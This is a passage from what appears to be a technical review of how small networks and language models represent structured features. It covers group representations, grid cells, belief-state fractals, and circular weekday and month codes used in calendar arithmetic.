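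Their network used two of the seven irreps, the one-dimensional irrep that separates even permutations from odd ones and the four-dimensional irrep that comes from shuffling coordinates. The traces of these two irreps explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and removing the unexplained part of the scores lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The input codes for the 120 permutations occupied 17 dimensions, one for the first irrep and 16 for the entries of the second irrep's 4 × 4 matrices. Multiplying two of these matrices requires all 16 entries of each, although four dimensions would have been enough to tell the permutations apart.

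Other networks learned other irreps, in different numbers and in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share the general algorithm, but which irreps they learn is largely arbitrary.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained under the same conditions and concluded that they use a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is the set of operations obtained by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed operation. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and those that send object 1 to place 3 form one of its cosets. McCracken and colleagues, whose own theory builds on cosets, describe the paper's finding as a refutation of the claim that networks generally use irreps.

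A simple construction shows how a network could use cosets to compose permutations of five objects. If *b* sends 1 to 4, and *a* sends 4 to 3, then *b* followed by *a* sends 1 to 3. One ReLU neuron can detect that both conditions hold and add one point to the score of every candidate permutation that sends 1 to 3. There are 125 such combinations, so 125 neurons cover them all. The correct permutation scores five points and any other scores at most three, because two different permutations send at least two objects to different places.

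This construction would pass most of the tests for irreps. The number of votes for a candidate is always one more than the trace score from the four-dimensional irrep. The input code has 25 yes-or-no entries, such as "sends 1 to 4", which span the same 16 dimensions as the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices, plus a constant. The other irrep is also consistent with this construction, since the even permutations are a subgroup and the odd ones are its other coset. Measuring which irreps are present in the codes and scores therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, and neither can deleting an irrep to see whether performance drops.

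The weights of individual neurons can distinguish a neuron that detects a coset, such as the permutations that send 1 to 4, from one that views the four-dimensional irrep from an arbitrary direction. The first needs only two different weights for the 120 permutations, while the second can have 120. Both are special cases of the form ⟨*y*, *R*(*g*)*x*⟩ that He and colleagues proved for single neurons. If *x* stands for object 1 and *y* for place 4, the weight is 4/5 for permutations that send 1 to 4 and −1/5 for all the others. Their theorem relates the directions in different layers to one another but doesn't single out the directions that correspond to objects and places. It also concerns neurons that square their input, and a ReLU's threshold might favour weights that separate a coset cleanly from the rest. It is therefore still an open question which directions training selects within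 an irrep, and the answer may differ between networks.

McCracken and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts by loosening the definition of a coset. On a cycle of 66, the circle at frequency 11 has only six points, and the eleven numbers that share a point form a coset. A cycle of 67 has no such cosets, because 67 is prime. But a ReLU neuron with cosine weights responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and McCracken and colleagues call these an approximate coset. Every type of network they trained on the cycle of 66 favoured frequencies with exact cosets. The researchers conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets.

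The looser definition removes much of the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Every single-frequency ReLU neuron on a cycle responds to an approximate coset, so results on cycles can't favour cosets over irreps. A test would have to use other groups, and McCracken and colleagues leave that for future work.

### From pairs to sequences

All these networks combine a small, fixed number of inputs. According to He and colleagues, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) studied sequences of group operations. They represented each operation by its effect on a fixed template vector, much like the shifted templates for modular addition. Their analysis used the alternating procedure of Kunin and colleagues and focused on how the network acquires its representations step by step.

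A network can compose a sequence of operations in more than one way, because their grouping doesn't affect the result. With enough layers, it can repeatedly combine neighbours in pairs, composing eight operations in three rounds. A network that reads one operation at a time has to keep the running product in its state and update it after each one. If each operation multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, the argument from group representations applies to the state.

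## Small networks trained to track a position or a hidden state

An animal walking in the dark can track its position by adding each movement to its running estimate, which neuroscientists call path integration. A network that predicts symbols from a source with a changing hidden state has a similar task, because it can use each new symbol to update its estimate of that state. Small networks trained on these two tasks develop representations with different shapes, for different reasons.

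### Turning on the spot

The simplest case is heading, the direction an animal or robot faces. Four left quarter-turns restore the original heading, so turns add modulo 360 degrees, and the matrix argument for rotations applies. The continuity argument also applies, because heading varies continuously.

Neither argument rules out a network that keeps the running total of its turns on a straight line, with 360° and 720° as separate points, and converts the total to a heading only when needed. But the total has no upper limit, while the activity of most artificial neurons does. The line also separates states that never need different treatment, such as 360° and 720°, which a ring would merge.

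Moving a state around a ring takes more than adding up inputs. If the heading is θ and the turning speed is ω, the state has to change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta) = \omega\,(-\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

The right-hand side multiplies the turning speed by the current state. If each degree of turn added the same vector to the state, the state would move in a straight line, so the network needs neurons that respond to particular combinations of heading and turning speed.

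Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, found such neurons in a trained network of 100 recurrently connected units, where each unit's activity feeds back into the others at the next time step. The network received a starting direction and then a turning speed at each of 500 time steps, and was trained to output the current heading. Some units, called compass units, responded to heading almost regardless of turning speed. Others, called shifters, responded to a heading combined with either clockwise or anticlockwise turning. The preferred headings in each group covered the whole circle.

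The connections between units explain how the network updates its heading. Compass units excite others with similar preferred headings and inhibit those with opposite ones, which sustains a single bump of activity on the ring. Clockwise shifters excite compass units slightly clockwise of their own heading, and anticlockwise shifters excite those slightly anticlockwise. When Cueva and colleagues cut the output of the clockwise shifters while the network was holding a constant heading, the bump drifted anticlockwise. When they cut the output of both kinds of shifter, the bump stayed in place. Cutting the compass units' output destroyed the bump. Fruit flies have a circuit with a similar layout.

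The experiment is weaker evidence that integrating turns produces a ring. The network received its starting direction as a sine and a cosine and had to output the sine and cosine of its heading, so the task already had a circle built in. Training had to find a way to hold a point on that circle and move it.

### Moving across a plane

Walking north on a plane never brings a walker back to the start, so a network can track position there without a circular representation. It can store the distances east and north as two separate features and add the east and north components of each movement to them. If the walker's positions fill a square evenly, this representation is separable.

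Mammals have a more elaborate code. Grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire whenever the animal is near any point of a triangular lattice that covers the floor. They are grouped into a few modules. Cells in one module share the same lattice, each shifted by a different amount, so the module's activity specifies the position only up to a whole number of lattice steps. Place cells, in the neighbouring hippocampus, typically fire at one or several locations with no regular pattern.

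*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains that modules of cells whose firing patterns are shifted copies of one another can cover a large space and still be easy to update. With one cell per position, updating is easy because the active cell and the movement determine the next cell, but covering a large space takes many cells. Cells with several scattered fields can cover more space because each position has its own combination of active cells, but the network has to learn separately how each step changes every combination.

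With one cell per position, a corridor with 99 positions takes 99 cells. Two modules that repeat every 9 and every 11 positions take only 20 cells in total, and each position still activates a different pair of cells. Moving four steps forward from any position shifts the activity four cells along in each module, wrapping around at the end. For example, position 50 activates cell 5 in the first module and cell 6 in the second, and four steps forward shift the activity to cells 0 and 10, which encode position 54.

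The matrix argument leads to the same kind of code. Let *g*(**x**) be the code for position **x**, and suppose that each movement **d** acts on it through a fixed matrix:

$$g(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d}) = W(\mathbf{d})\,g(\mathbf{x})$$

*On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) treats these matrices as a group representation. If the code must also have the same length at every position, it consists of pairs cos(**k**·**x**), sin(**k**·**x**), apart from constants, and a movement **d** rotates each pair by the angle **k**·**d**. Without the length condition, the code can also be a straight line. For example, one-dimensional position can be coded as (*x*, 1), and for each step there is a fixed matrix that adds it to *x*. The circles therefore come from movement combined with a limit on activity.

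Noise is another reason for periodic codes. Papadimitriou (2016), in *On the optimality of grid cells*, proved that in one dimension, with Gaussian noise, a population of neurons is most sensitive to small displacements when its responses are nearly sine waves of position. A second population, out of phase with the first, makes it possible to compute the displacement, and together the two give the coordinates of a point on a circle.

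Lattice shape affects whether the code is irreducible. Two plane waves at right angles give a square lattice, and their phases, each of which lies on a circle, are independent if the animal roams evenly. A triangular lattice takes three waves whose directions differ by 120°. Their phases always add up to a constant, so any two determine the third. Treating the three circles as separate features would hide that constraint.

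Even with these arguments, the task does not settle the code. Dorrell and Whittington report which codes are best for neurons whose activity cannot be negative and has a fixed total length. If neurons are plentiful, the answer is always place cells. If they are scarce, it depends on the objective:

| Objective | Only encode position | Also update it after each movement |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding extra distance between codes that are already far apart | Place cells | One grid module |
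| Stops rewarding distance once two codes are easy to tell apart | Cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

### What emerged in trained navigators

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to output its *x* and *y* coordinates from its speed and direction at each step. Nothing in the input or the output was periodic, but some units became active at points on a lattice. Others responded in parallel bands, along a wall, or in irregular patches.

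The lattices repeated only a few times, and their shape depended on the shape of the arena. They were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas real grid cells keep their triangular pattern in a square room. The lattices appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise, penalized high activity, and set the speed to zero for much of the time so that the network had to keep its position estimate steady. The network had to report *x* and *y* with or without these additions, so that requirement alone did not produce the lattices.

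Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation for the hexagonal pattern in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Their recurrent networks had to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition. These targets vary most strongly at one spatial frequency, so a network with limited capacity does best to represent waves of that frequency, though the waves can run in many directions.

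The restriction to nonnegative activity then favours three waves at 120°. Their sum ranges from −1.5 to 3, so adding 1.5 makes it nonnegative. The sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2, so it needs an added 2. Relative to the typical size of the variation, the added constant is about 1.2 for three waves and 2 for two. The networks that Sorscher and colleagues trained with nonnegative activity developed hexagonal grid cells.

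### How much of the grid comes from the task

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the activation function, the training method and the way the output encoded position. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed units resembling grid cells, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit had a high enough grid score.

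The encoding of the output mattered most. Grids did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of simple bumps, and they appeared reliably only when it had a specific form of peak and surround. The width of that target determined the spacing of the grid, and almost every network had just one spacing. In a dense search of the settings where Sorscher's theory allows grids, with a closely related target, one run in 1,086 scored better than the standard grid-forming networks, but repeating that run's settings with two other random seeds did not reproduce the result.

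Supporters of the theory replied that grids emerge robustly where it predicts them and not otherwise. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that trained networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. Both claims can be true, because a theory can correctly identify the extra ingredients that a result depends on. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider fine-tuning a decisive objection, since the brain might use exactly those settings, but they point out that real place cells lack the inhibitory surround. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtains hexagons by adding a different constraint, which requires a short movement to shift the code by the same distance whatever the direction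 of the movement.

Training a network only to encode position well can produce hexagonal cells, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30° from each other. When researchers add path integration to the same objectives, the lattices line up and differ only by shifts. Rotations require this alignment, because a network can rotate a wave only if it has both the cosine and the sine at the same frequency and in the same direction. Path integration therefore explains why the waves form circles, but which waves the network uses depends on other constraints.

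Grid cells may also be unnecessary to the networks that have them. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which recurrent networks with an ordinary velocity input tracked position mainly through band-like units and did not need their grid cells. These networks split position tracking in the plane into two one-dimensional problems, solved each with a ring, and used the grid cells mainly to produce the required output. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that selectively disrupted grid cells also impaired path integration.

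### Why uncertainty takes two dimensions

The second task starts from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best hold a probability for each state, known as a belief state. Suppose the source has three states and the current belief is (η₁, η₂, η₃). The probability of any future sequence *w* is then

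$$P(w) = \eta_1 P(w\mid 1) + \eta_2 P(w\mid 2) + \eta_3 P(w\mid 3)$$

The three conditional probabilities depend on the source, not on what the observer has seen. Every prediction, however far ahead, is therefore a weighted sum of the same three probabilities in the belief, so a linear readout can extract it from the belief.

The three numbers add up to one, so the possible beliefs lie in the triangle described earlier, whose two coordinates are not independent. One dimension would be enough only if the future of one state were always a fixed mixture of the futures of the other two.

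An example is a source with three states, A, B and C. At each step, it emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees an A should update them to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and then to (0.66, 0.17, 0.17) once the source has had a chance to move. If the next letter is B, the probabilities after the next possible move are (0.31, 0.53, 0.15). If B had come before A, the first two numbers would be swapped.

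Each letter thus has its own rule for moving points within the triangle. Each rule turns the set of all beliefs that can arise into a smaller, distorted copy, and the copies together make up the whole set. Such a set is typically a fractal, so the theory predicts an intricate pattern that would be hard to find by accident.

### The fractal inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a three-state source called Mess3, without giving it the hidden states. They then computed the correct belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear regression from the network's activations to those beliefs. The 64-dimensional activations, projected onto a two-dimensional subspace, formed the predicted fractal.

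A flexible regression can sometimes find a pattern that is not there, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data reproduced it on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 is still a fairly easy test, because the output layer needs two dimensions just to predict three symbols, and the next-symbol probabilities already identify the belief. In a second source, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. This source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the network must remember the first bit to predict the third.

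This source has 36 distinct belief states in four dimensions. Distances between them in the network's representation matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information useful only for predicting later symbols. No single layer contained the full geometry, but the regression worked when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all the layers.

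The theory specifies what information an optimal predictor must keep, but it does not require a linear code. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. So the task does not require the linear geometry, though training tends to find it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this geometry to update its beliefs, which would require intervening on the activations.

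### When beliefs come apart

If a source consists of several independent parts, a joint belief about all of them can take far more dimensions than a separate belief about each. Five parts with three states each have 243 joint states, so a general belief over these takes 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take two dimensions each, or ten in all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate beliefs lose no information if the parts start out independent and each symbol updates every part separately. The parts may still influence one another through the symbols they emit.

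With the separate code, not every future probability is a weighted sum of the belief, because the probability of a joint outcome is a product of one probability for each part. An output layer can still compute such products easily, because adding scores multiplies probabilities.

The probabilities for two hidden coins cannot always be tracked separately. Suppose a report gives both faces correctly 80 per cent of the time and is otherwise one of the four possible reports, chosen at random. After a report of two heads, the probability of two heads is 0.85 and each other combination has probability 0.05. Each coin is therefore heads with probability 0.9. Treating the coins as independent would put the probability of two tails at 0.01, a fifth of the correct value. The coins are linked because the report is either right about both or uninformative about both.

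Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on five such parts, combining their outputs into 432 arbitrary symbols so that the five components could not be read from the symbols' names. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end. A joint code would have needed 135 dimensions and separate beliefs 10. Each part had its own roughly two-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Larger networks, trained without weight decay and with room for all 242 dimensions of the joint code, also kept the parts separate.

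In another experiment, random symbols replaced some of the real ones. This links the parts, just as the unreliable report links the coins. The networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded to capture the links. Shai and colleagues interpret the early collapse as a built-in preference for representing the parts separately. It could also happen because small networks tend to learn the strongest patterns first, and each part's own state probably accounts for more of the predictable variation than the links do. Recurrent networks gave similar results, though with less sharply defined dimensions as they grew.

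The separation stops at the individual parts, each of which still has a two-dimensional belief whose coordinates constrain each other. A large model of a complicated world could therefore contain many small irreducible features rather than one large one, if the world's parts are nearly independent given the text.

### Estimates in a language model

For natural text, nobody knows the correct hidden states. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the model's states traced a smooth curve. They traced another curve when the standard deviation varied.

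Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to recognize the mean. The probes were 87 per cent accurate at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last, but a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked only for nearby values. When the researchers tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to 500 by going halfway along the straight line towards 700, its predictions centred on 500 but were much too spread out. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

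The output layer alone doesn't explain the curve. Up to a constant, the log-probability of the number *i* under a normal distribution with mean μ is (*i*μ − *i*²/2)/σ², which is the nearest-value score from earlier divided by σ². With σ fixed and suitable biases, a straight line for μ would therefore be enough. A curve makes more sense if states represent probabilities linearly, as in the three-state example. The midpoint between the states for 300 and 700 would then represent an equal mixture of the two distributions, which has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. This interpretation is consistent with the failed intervention, but Sarfati and colleagues did not test it.

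Most of these states also involve little uncertainty about the mean. After 100 numbers the standard error is only 10, so the curve mainly reflects the estimated mean. A more informative case is when the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly, but its predictions became much broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

### Loops and uncertainty together

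Tracking a state pushes a network toward irreducible multidimensional features when continuing to move in one direction brings the state back to its starting point, as turning does, or when uncertainty about the state does not split into independent parts. Both conditions apply to a robot that is unsure of its heading. Step-by-step updating alone does not require such features, since two separate counters can track a walk across a plane.

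Averaging the points (cos θ, sin θ) over the robot's possible headings gives a point inside the unit circle. Its angle is the best estimate of the heading, and its distance from the centre reflects confidence in that estimate. A turn rotates the point, and noise in the turn pulls it inwards, so the possible beliefs fill a disc.

One disc can't distinguish all beliefs about heading. If north and south are equally likely, the point is at the centre, which is also where it is when the heading is completely unknown. A second disc, at frequency 2, separates these two cases because north and south share the same point on its edge. Representing any belief about heading exactly would need a disc at every frequency, but the first is enough for a robot that only ever has one plausible heading.

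## Weekdays and months in language models

Finding the month six months after August is addition modulo 12, and language models represent the months as points on a circle. If a circle in a model's activations implies a rotation in its computation, that rotation should appear in calendar arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". The prompts paired every month with additions of one to twelve months, and every weekday with additions of one to seven days. An answer counted as correct if the model scored the right month or day higher than all the others.

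| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for both weekdays and months but did no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so a circle is not enough for a model to do it. The two larger models could do the sums with weekdays and months, but their accuracy was trivial when the same sums were written in symbols, as in 5 + 3 (mod 7). A model that can do calendar arithmetic may still use its circle, and interventions on the activations can test this.

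### Moving Monday to Thursday

Engels and colleagues intervened at the position of the starting word, such as "Monday". They reduced the model's states there to the five directions in which the states varied most, then fitted a linear map, which they call a circular probe, from those directions to a circle with day *k* at an angle of 2π*k*/7. To make the model treat Monday as Thursday, they put the state at Thursday's point on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average over all the prompts.

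Thursday's point came from the formula for the circle, not a real Thursday prompt. After the intervention, only two coordinates at that position indicated which day the question was about. In early layers, the intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole state with that of a real Thursday prompt, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than swapping all five directions and leaving the rest of the state unchanged, perhaps because the rest still contained some information about Monday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last position of the prompt.

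The researchers also placed the state at points off the circle, using 100 angles and distances from the centre of up to twice the circle's radius. They concluded from Mistral's preferred answers that the model reads the day from the angle. This fits the description of the weekday feature as a cone.

A plane that the team had found with a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text worked nearly as well as the circular probe fitted to arithmetic prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving a state within that plane put the new answer's score 2.01 points above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe. At layer 6, the plane from layer 8 still produced a lead of 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect. The model thus seems to use the same weekday circle for arithmetic as for other text.

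Points between the named days also have meaning. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's states along the circle towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. Times of day therefore fill some of the gaps between the seven days, which makes the feature harder to split into lower-dimensional features.

To see how the model represents the answer rather than the starting day, Engels and colleagues looked at the last position of the prompt, where no circle was visible in the strongest directions. They subtracted everything that the starting day or the number of days could predict separately. In layer 25 of Mistral, what remained formed a very clear circle of answer days. They suggested that the model might be using the clock or the pizza algorithm, since small networks that add with either one end up with a circle of answers. But a model could also find the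 answer in some other way and still place it on the weekday circle because the answer is a weekday.

### Fourteen, then February

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model that Engels and his team used, rotates along its calendar circle. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with versions for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock. They also gave it plain sums such as "6 + 8 =".

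The first step was to find where the model adds. Distributed alignment search trains a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts has the same effect as swapping one part of the question. For example, if the subspace for the starting month holds that month and nothing else, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

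At the last position of the prompt, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, these swaps worked 93 per cent of the time for the starting month and 98 per cent for the number of months. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the whole answer worked 85 per cent of the time for months and 98 per cent for weekdays. The model therefore combines the starting point and the number to add mostly in this one feed-forward layer, which it also uses for hours and plain sums.

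A circle of answers did not appear reliably at that position until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. This is only weak evidence against rotation, because the probe could have missed a fainter circle at layer 18. It searched only the five strongest directions, and Engels and his team found their circle of answers only after subtracting other influences.

Patching between different kinds of question gives much stronger evidence. A rotation around a twelve-month circle would end at the same point, February, whether the sum was 2, 14 or 26, while ordinary addition would keep those sums distinct. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace at layer 18 from month questions into unrelated plain sums. When the month question was "six months after August" (8 + 6), the model completed the plain sum with 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although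 the answer to both is March.

The model gave the expected number in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. The researchers suggest that the answers are sometimes 100 too high because calendar sums are always small, so the model never has to represent their hundreds digit.

Patching in the opposite direction also worked. Copying the subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. On months, their success rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on ordinary month questions.

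The patches also show where some mistakes come from. When the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into a plain sum still revealed the correct total 63 per cent of the time. In this example, the model had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

Its errors follow the same pattern. The model answered every month question with a sum of 12 or less correctly, but only 55 per cent of the others. A rotation would be no less accurate across the turn of the year, because December and January are neighbours on the circle, like any other consecutive months.

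This pattern of errors may not hold for other models or prompts. Of the 144 questions that add one to twelve months, 78 go past December. Llama-3.1-8B got about two thirds of those right, whereas Llama 3 8B got 77 right with the prompt that Engels and his team used. The older model may be better at the last step, the prompt may make that step easier, or the older model may add by a different method.

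### Circles of the wrong length

The model represents the sum on circles, although it does not rotate along the calendar circle. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to recover the sine and cosine of the total at every period up to 150. The probes worked best at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and also found a strong but less sharply defined signal at long periods, including 50 and 100. Researchers had already found such base-10 periods in how language models represent and add numbers, and one account describes them as part of a helix. Without further training, the same probes found the same circles when the model was given questions about months, weekdays and hours.

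The circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 arrange numbers by their decimal digits, and multiples of 12 have no special position on them. The sums 2 and 14 both mean February, so they would share a point on a calendar circle of period 12. At period 10 they are instead at 72° and 144°, and at period 5 they are at 144° and 288°. The sums 4 and 14 share a point at periods 2, 5 and 10, and lie opposite each other at period 20.

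Changing a state's position on these circles changed the calendar answer as expected on average. However, the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, and even then the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers must therefore also use other information.

The team then traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. They picked the neurons whose output weights point mostly into the subspace that holds the answer to plain sums. To test these neurons, they switched off either the 28 or all the others in the layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with calendar questions limited to additions of up to one full cycle.

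| Task | Layer intact | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |

All four tasks thus rely heavily on the same few neurons. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so the model has other ways to reach the answer. When only these 28 neurons were active, most errors in plain sums involved large numbers, which suggests that the group lacks some neurons with long periods.

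Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, and its output moves the state on the circle with the same period. Their computation fits the argument that adding angles requires products of coordinates. In this type of layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, after passing one of them through a smooth function similar to the ReLU. In hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between these two factors. For example, one neuron has a factor that is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and another that is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Their product is therefore active for one of the combinations whose total is one more than a multiple of 5. The outputs of all the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector that points to the sum's place on the period-5 circle.

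Two neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. Switching off only these two shifted probability from the correct month to the months next to it, as expected from the margin calculation for a hundred values, in which a coordinate of period 2 contributed most to separating neighbouring numbers.

The argument from rotations therefore describes part of this mechanism fairly well, since the model adds around cycles of 2, 5 and 10 and has neurons that supply the products a rotation needs. But the argument would not have predicted those cycles. The model reuses its ordinary addition, rather than using the periods of 12 for months and 7 for weekdays that one would expect from the task.

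### What the calendar circle does

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they concern different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the state at the word for the starting day or month, in early layers, and the model answered as if the question had named a different day or month. Feucht and colleagues examined a later stage, at the end of the prompt, after the model had turned August into something that behaves like the number 8.

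A circle is enough for that conversion, because a neuron can respond most strongly to August and another layer can then supply the properties of 8. The intervention with averaged states suggests that this is possible in practice, since it left later layers only two coordinates from which to identify the day or month. The circle represents the starting day or month, but the results on Llama-3.1-8B do not indicate that the model moves along it.

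The model probably doesn't need rotation to produce the circle of answers in layers 22 to 25 either. By then it is about to output the word "February", and it may just be producing its usual representation of that word, one of twelve arranged in a circle. This would also explain the circle of answers that Engels and his team found in Mistral.

How the model gets from 14 to February is still unknown. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step, in which the model has to account for the length of the cycle. A lookup table with one entry per sum would be enough for this step. Accuracy drops for larger sums, as we would expect if the model had learned some entries better than others.

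Weekdays are harder to interpret because they have no agreed numbering. When the researchers patched weekday questions into plain sums, the numbers came out as if Monday were 5. When they steered the model along the base-10 circles, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0. They call this messy and do not claim to understand it, but the two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, sums from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday. The weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, and at those periods 10 to 16 are equivalent to 0 to 6.

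The finding also covers only a single model with 8 billion parameters, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models work the same way. They tested three cycles, and only with questions that require counting forwards a given number of steps. The model might use a different method to find the month four months before July, or the number of months from July to September.

### A circle from word counts

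GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in circles even though it can't add months. Llama-3.1-8B can add months, but it doesn't do so by rotating along its circle. So the need to add can't easily explain why the circles exist. Word co-occurrence is a better candidate, and Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months in word2vec to it.

Their explanation starts from a table with a row and a column for every word. Each entry measures how much more often two words appear close together than expected by chance. Word2vec and similar methods use the table's strongest patterns to find vectors whose inner products reproduce the table as well as the number of dimensions allows. Each pattern is a list of numbers, one for each word, that changes only in size when multiplied by the table.

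Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval *d* between them, whichever months they are, and call it *C*(*d*). Multiplying the table by a cosine with frequency *f* gives

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi f(m+d)}{12} = \left[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi f d}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi f m}{12}$$

The sine terms cancel because an interval counts the same forwards and backwards. This leaves the original cosine multiplied by the factor in square brackets, which measures the strength of that frequency. A sine is multiplied by the same factor, so patterns of equal strength come in pairs, and each pair places the months on a circle.

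If the association between two months halves with each additional month between them, its frequency-1 component has a strength of 1.98, compared with 0.98 at frequency 2 and 0.33 at frequency 6. Low frequencies are strongest because the association declines smoothly with the interval, which explains why the months appear in calendar order.

The circle also survives without the month pairs. Karkada and colleagues built the table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia, deleted the entries for pairs of months, and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still appeared in the right order around the circle. (The plot omits May, which is also an ordinary verb.) The inner products of the month vectors came close to the deleted entries.

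The restored circle depends on the limited number of dimensions. Vectors with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the altered table in full, including the deletions. With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors keep only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern is strong because many words follow it. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August".

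The researchers make this precise with a model in which every seasonal word *i* has a favourite time of year $t_i$. Its probability at time *t* is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\left(1 + g(t-t_i)\right)$$

where *g* peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, the association between any two of them depends only on the difference between their favourite times. The strength of each seasonal pattern then grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the entries for twelve months affects at most 144 of them, however many other seasonal words there are, so in a large vocabulary the deletion hardly matters.

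Adding a few strongly seasonal words to a table of months without any month pairs restored the months' calendar order. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not have this effect.

The test altered a table of word counts rather than retraining a language model on altered text, so it can't show directly that a language model would keep its circle. The evidence for language models is that the same formulas describe the shapes of their internal states well. Karkada and colleagues also cite findings that language models learn simple statistics, such as those of word pairs, before more complex ones. If so, the circle would already exist when a model begins to learn calendar arithmetic.

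### Chords and stars

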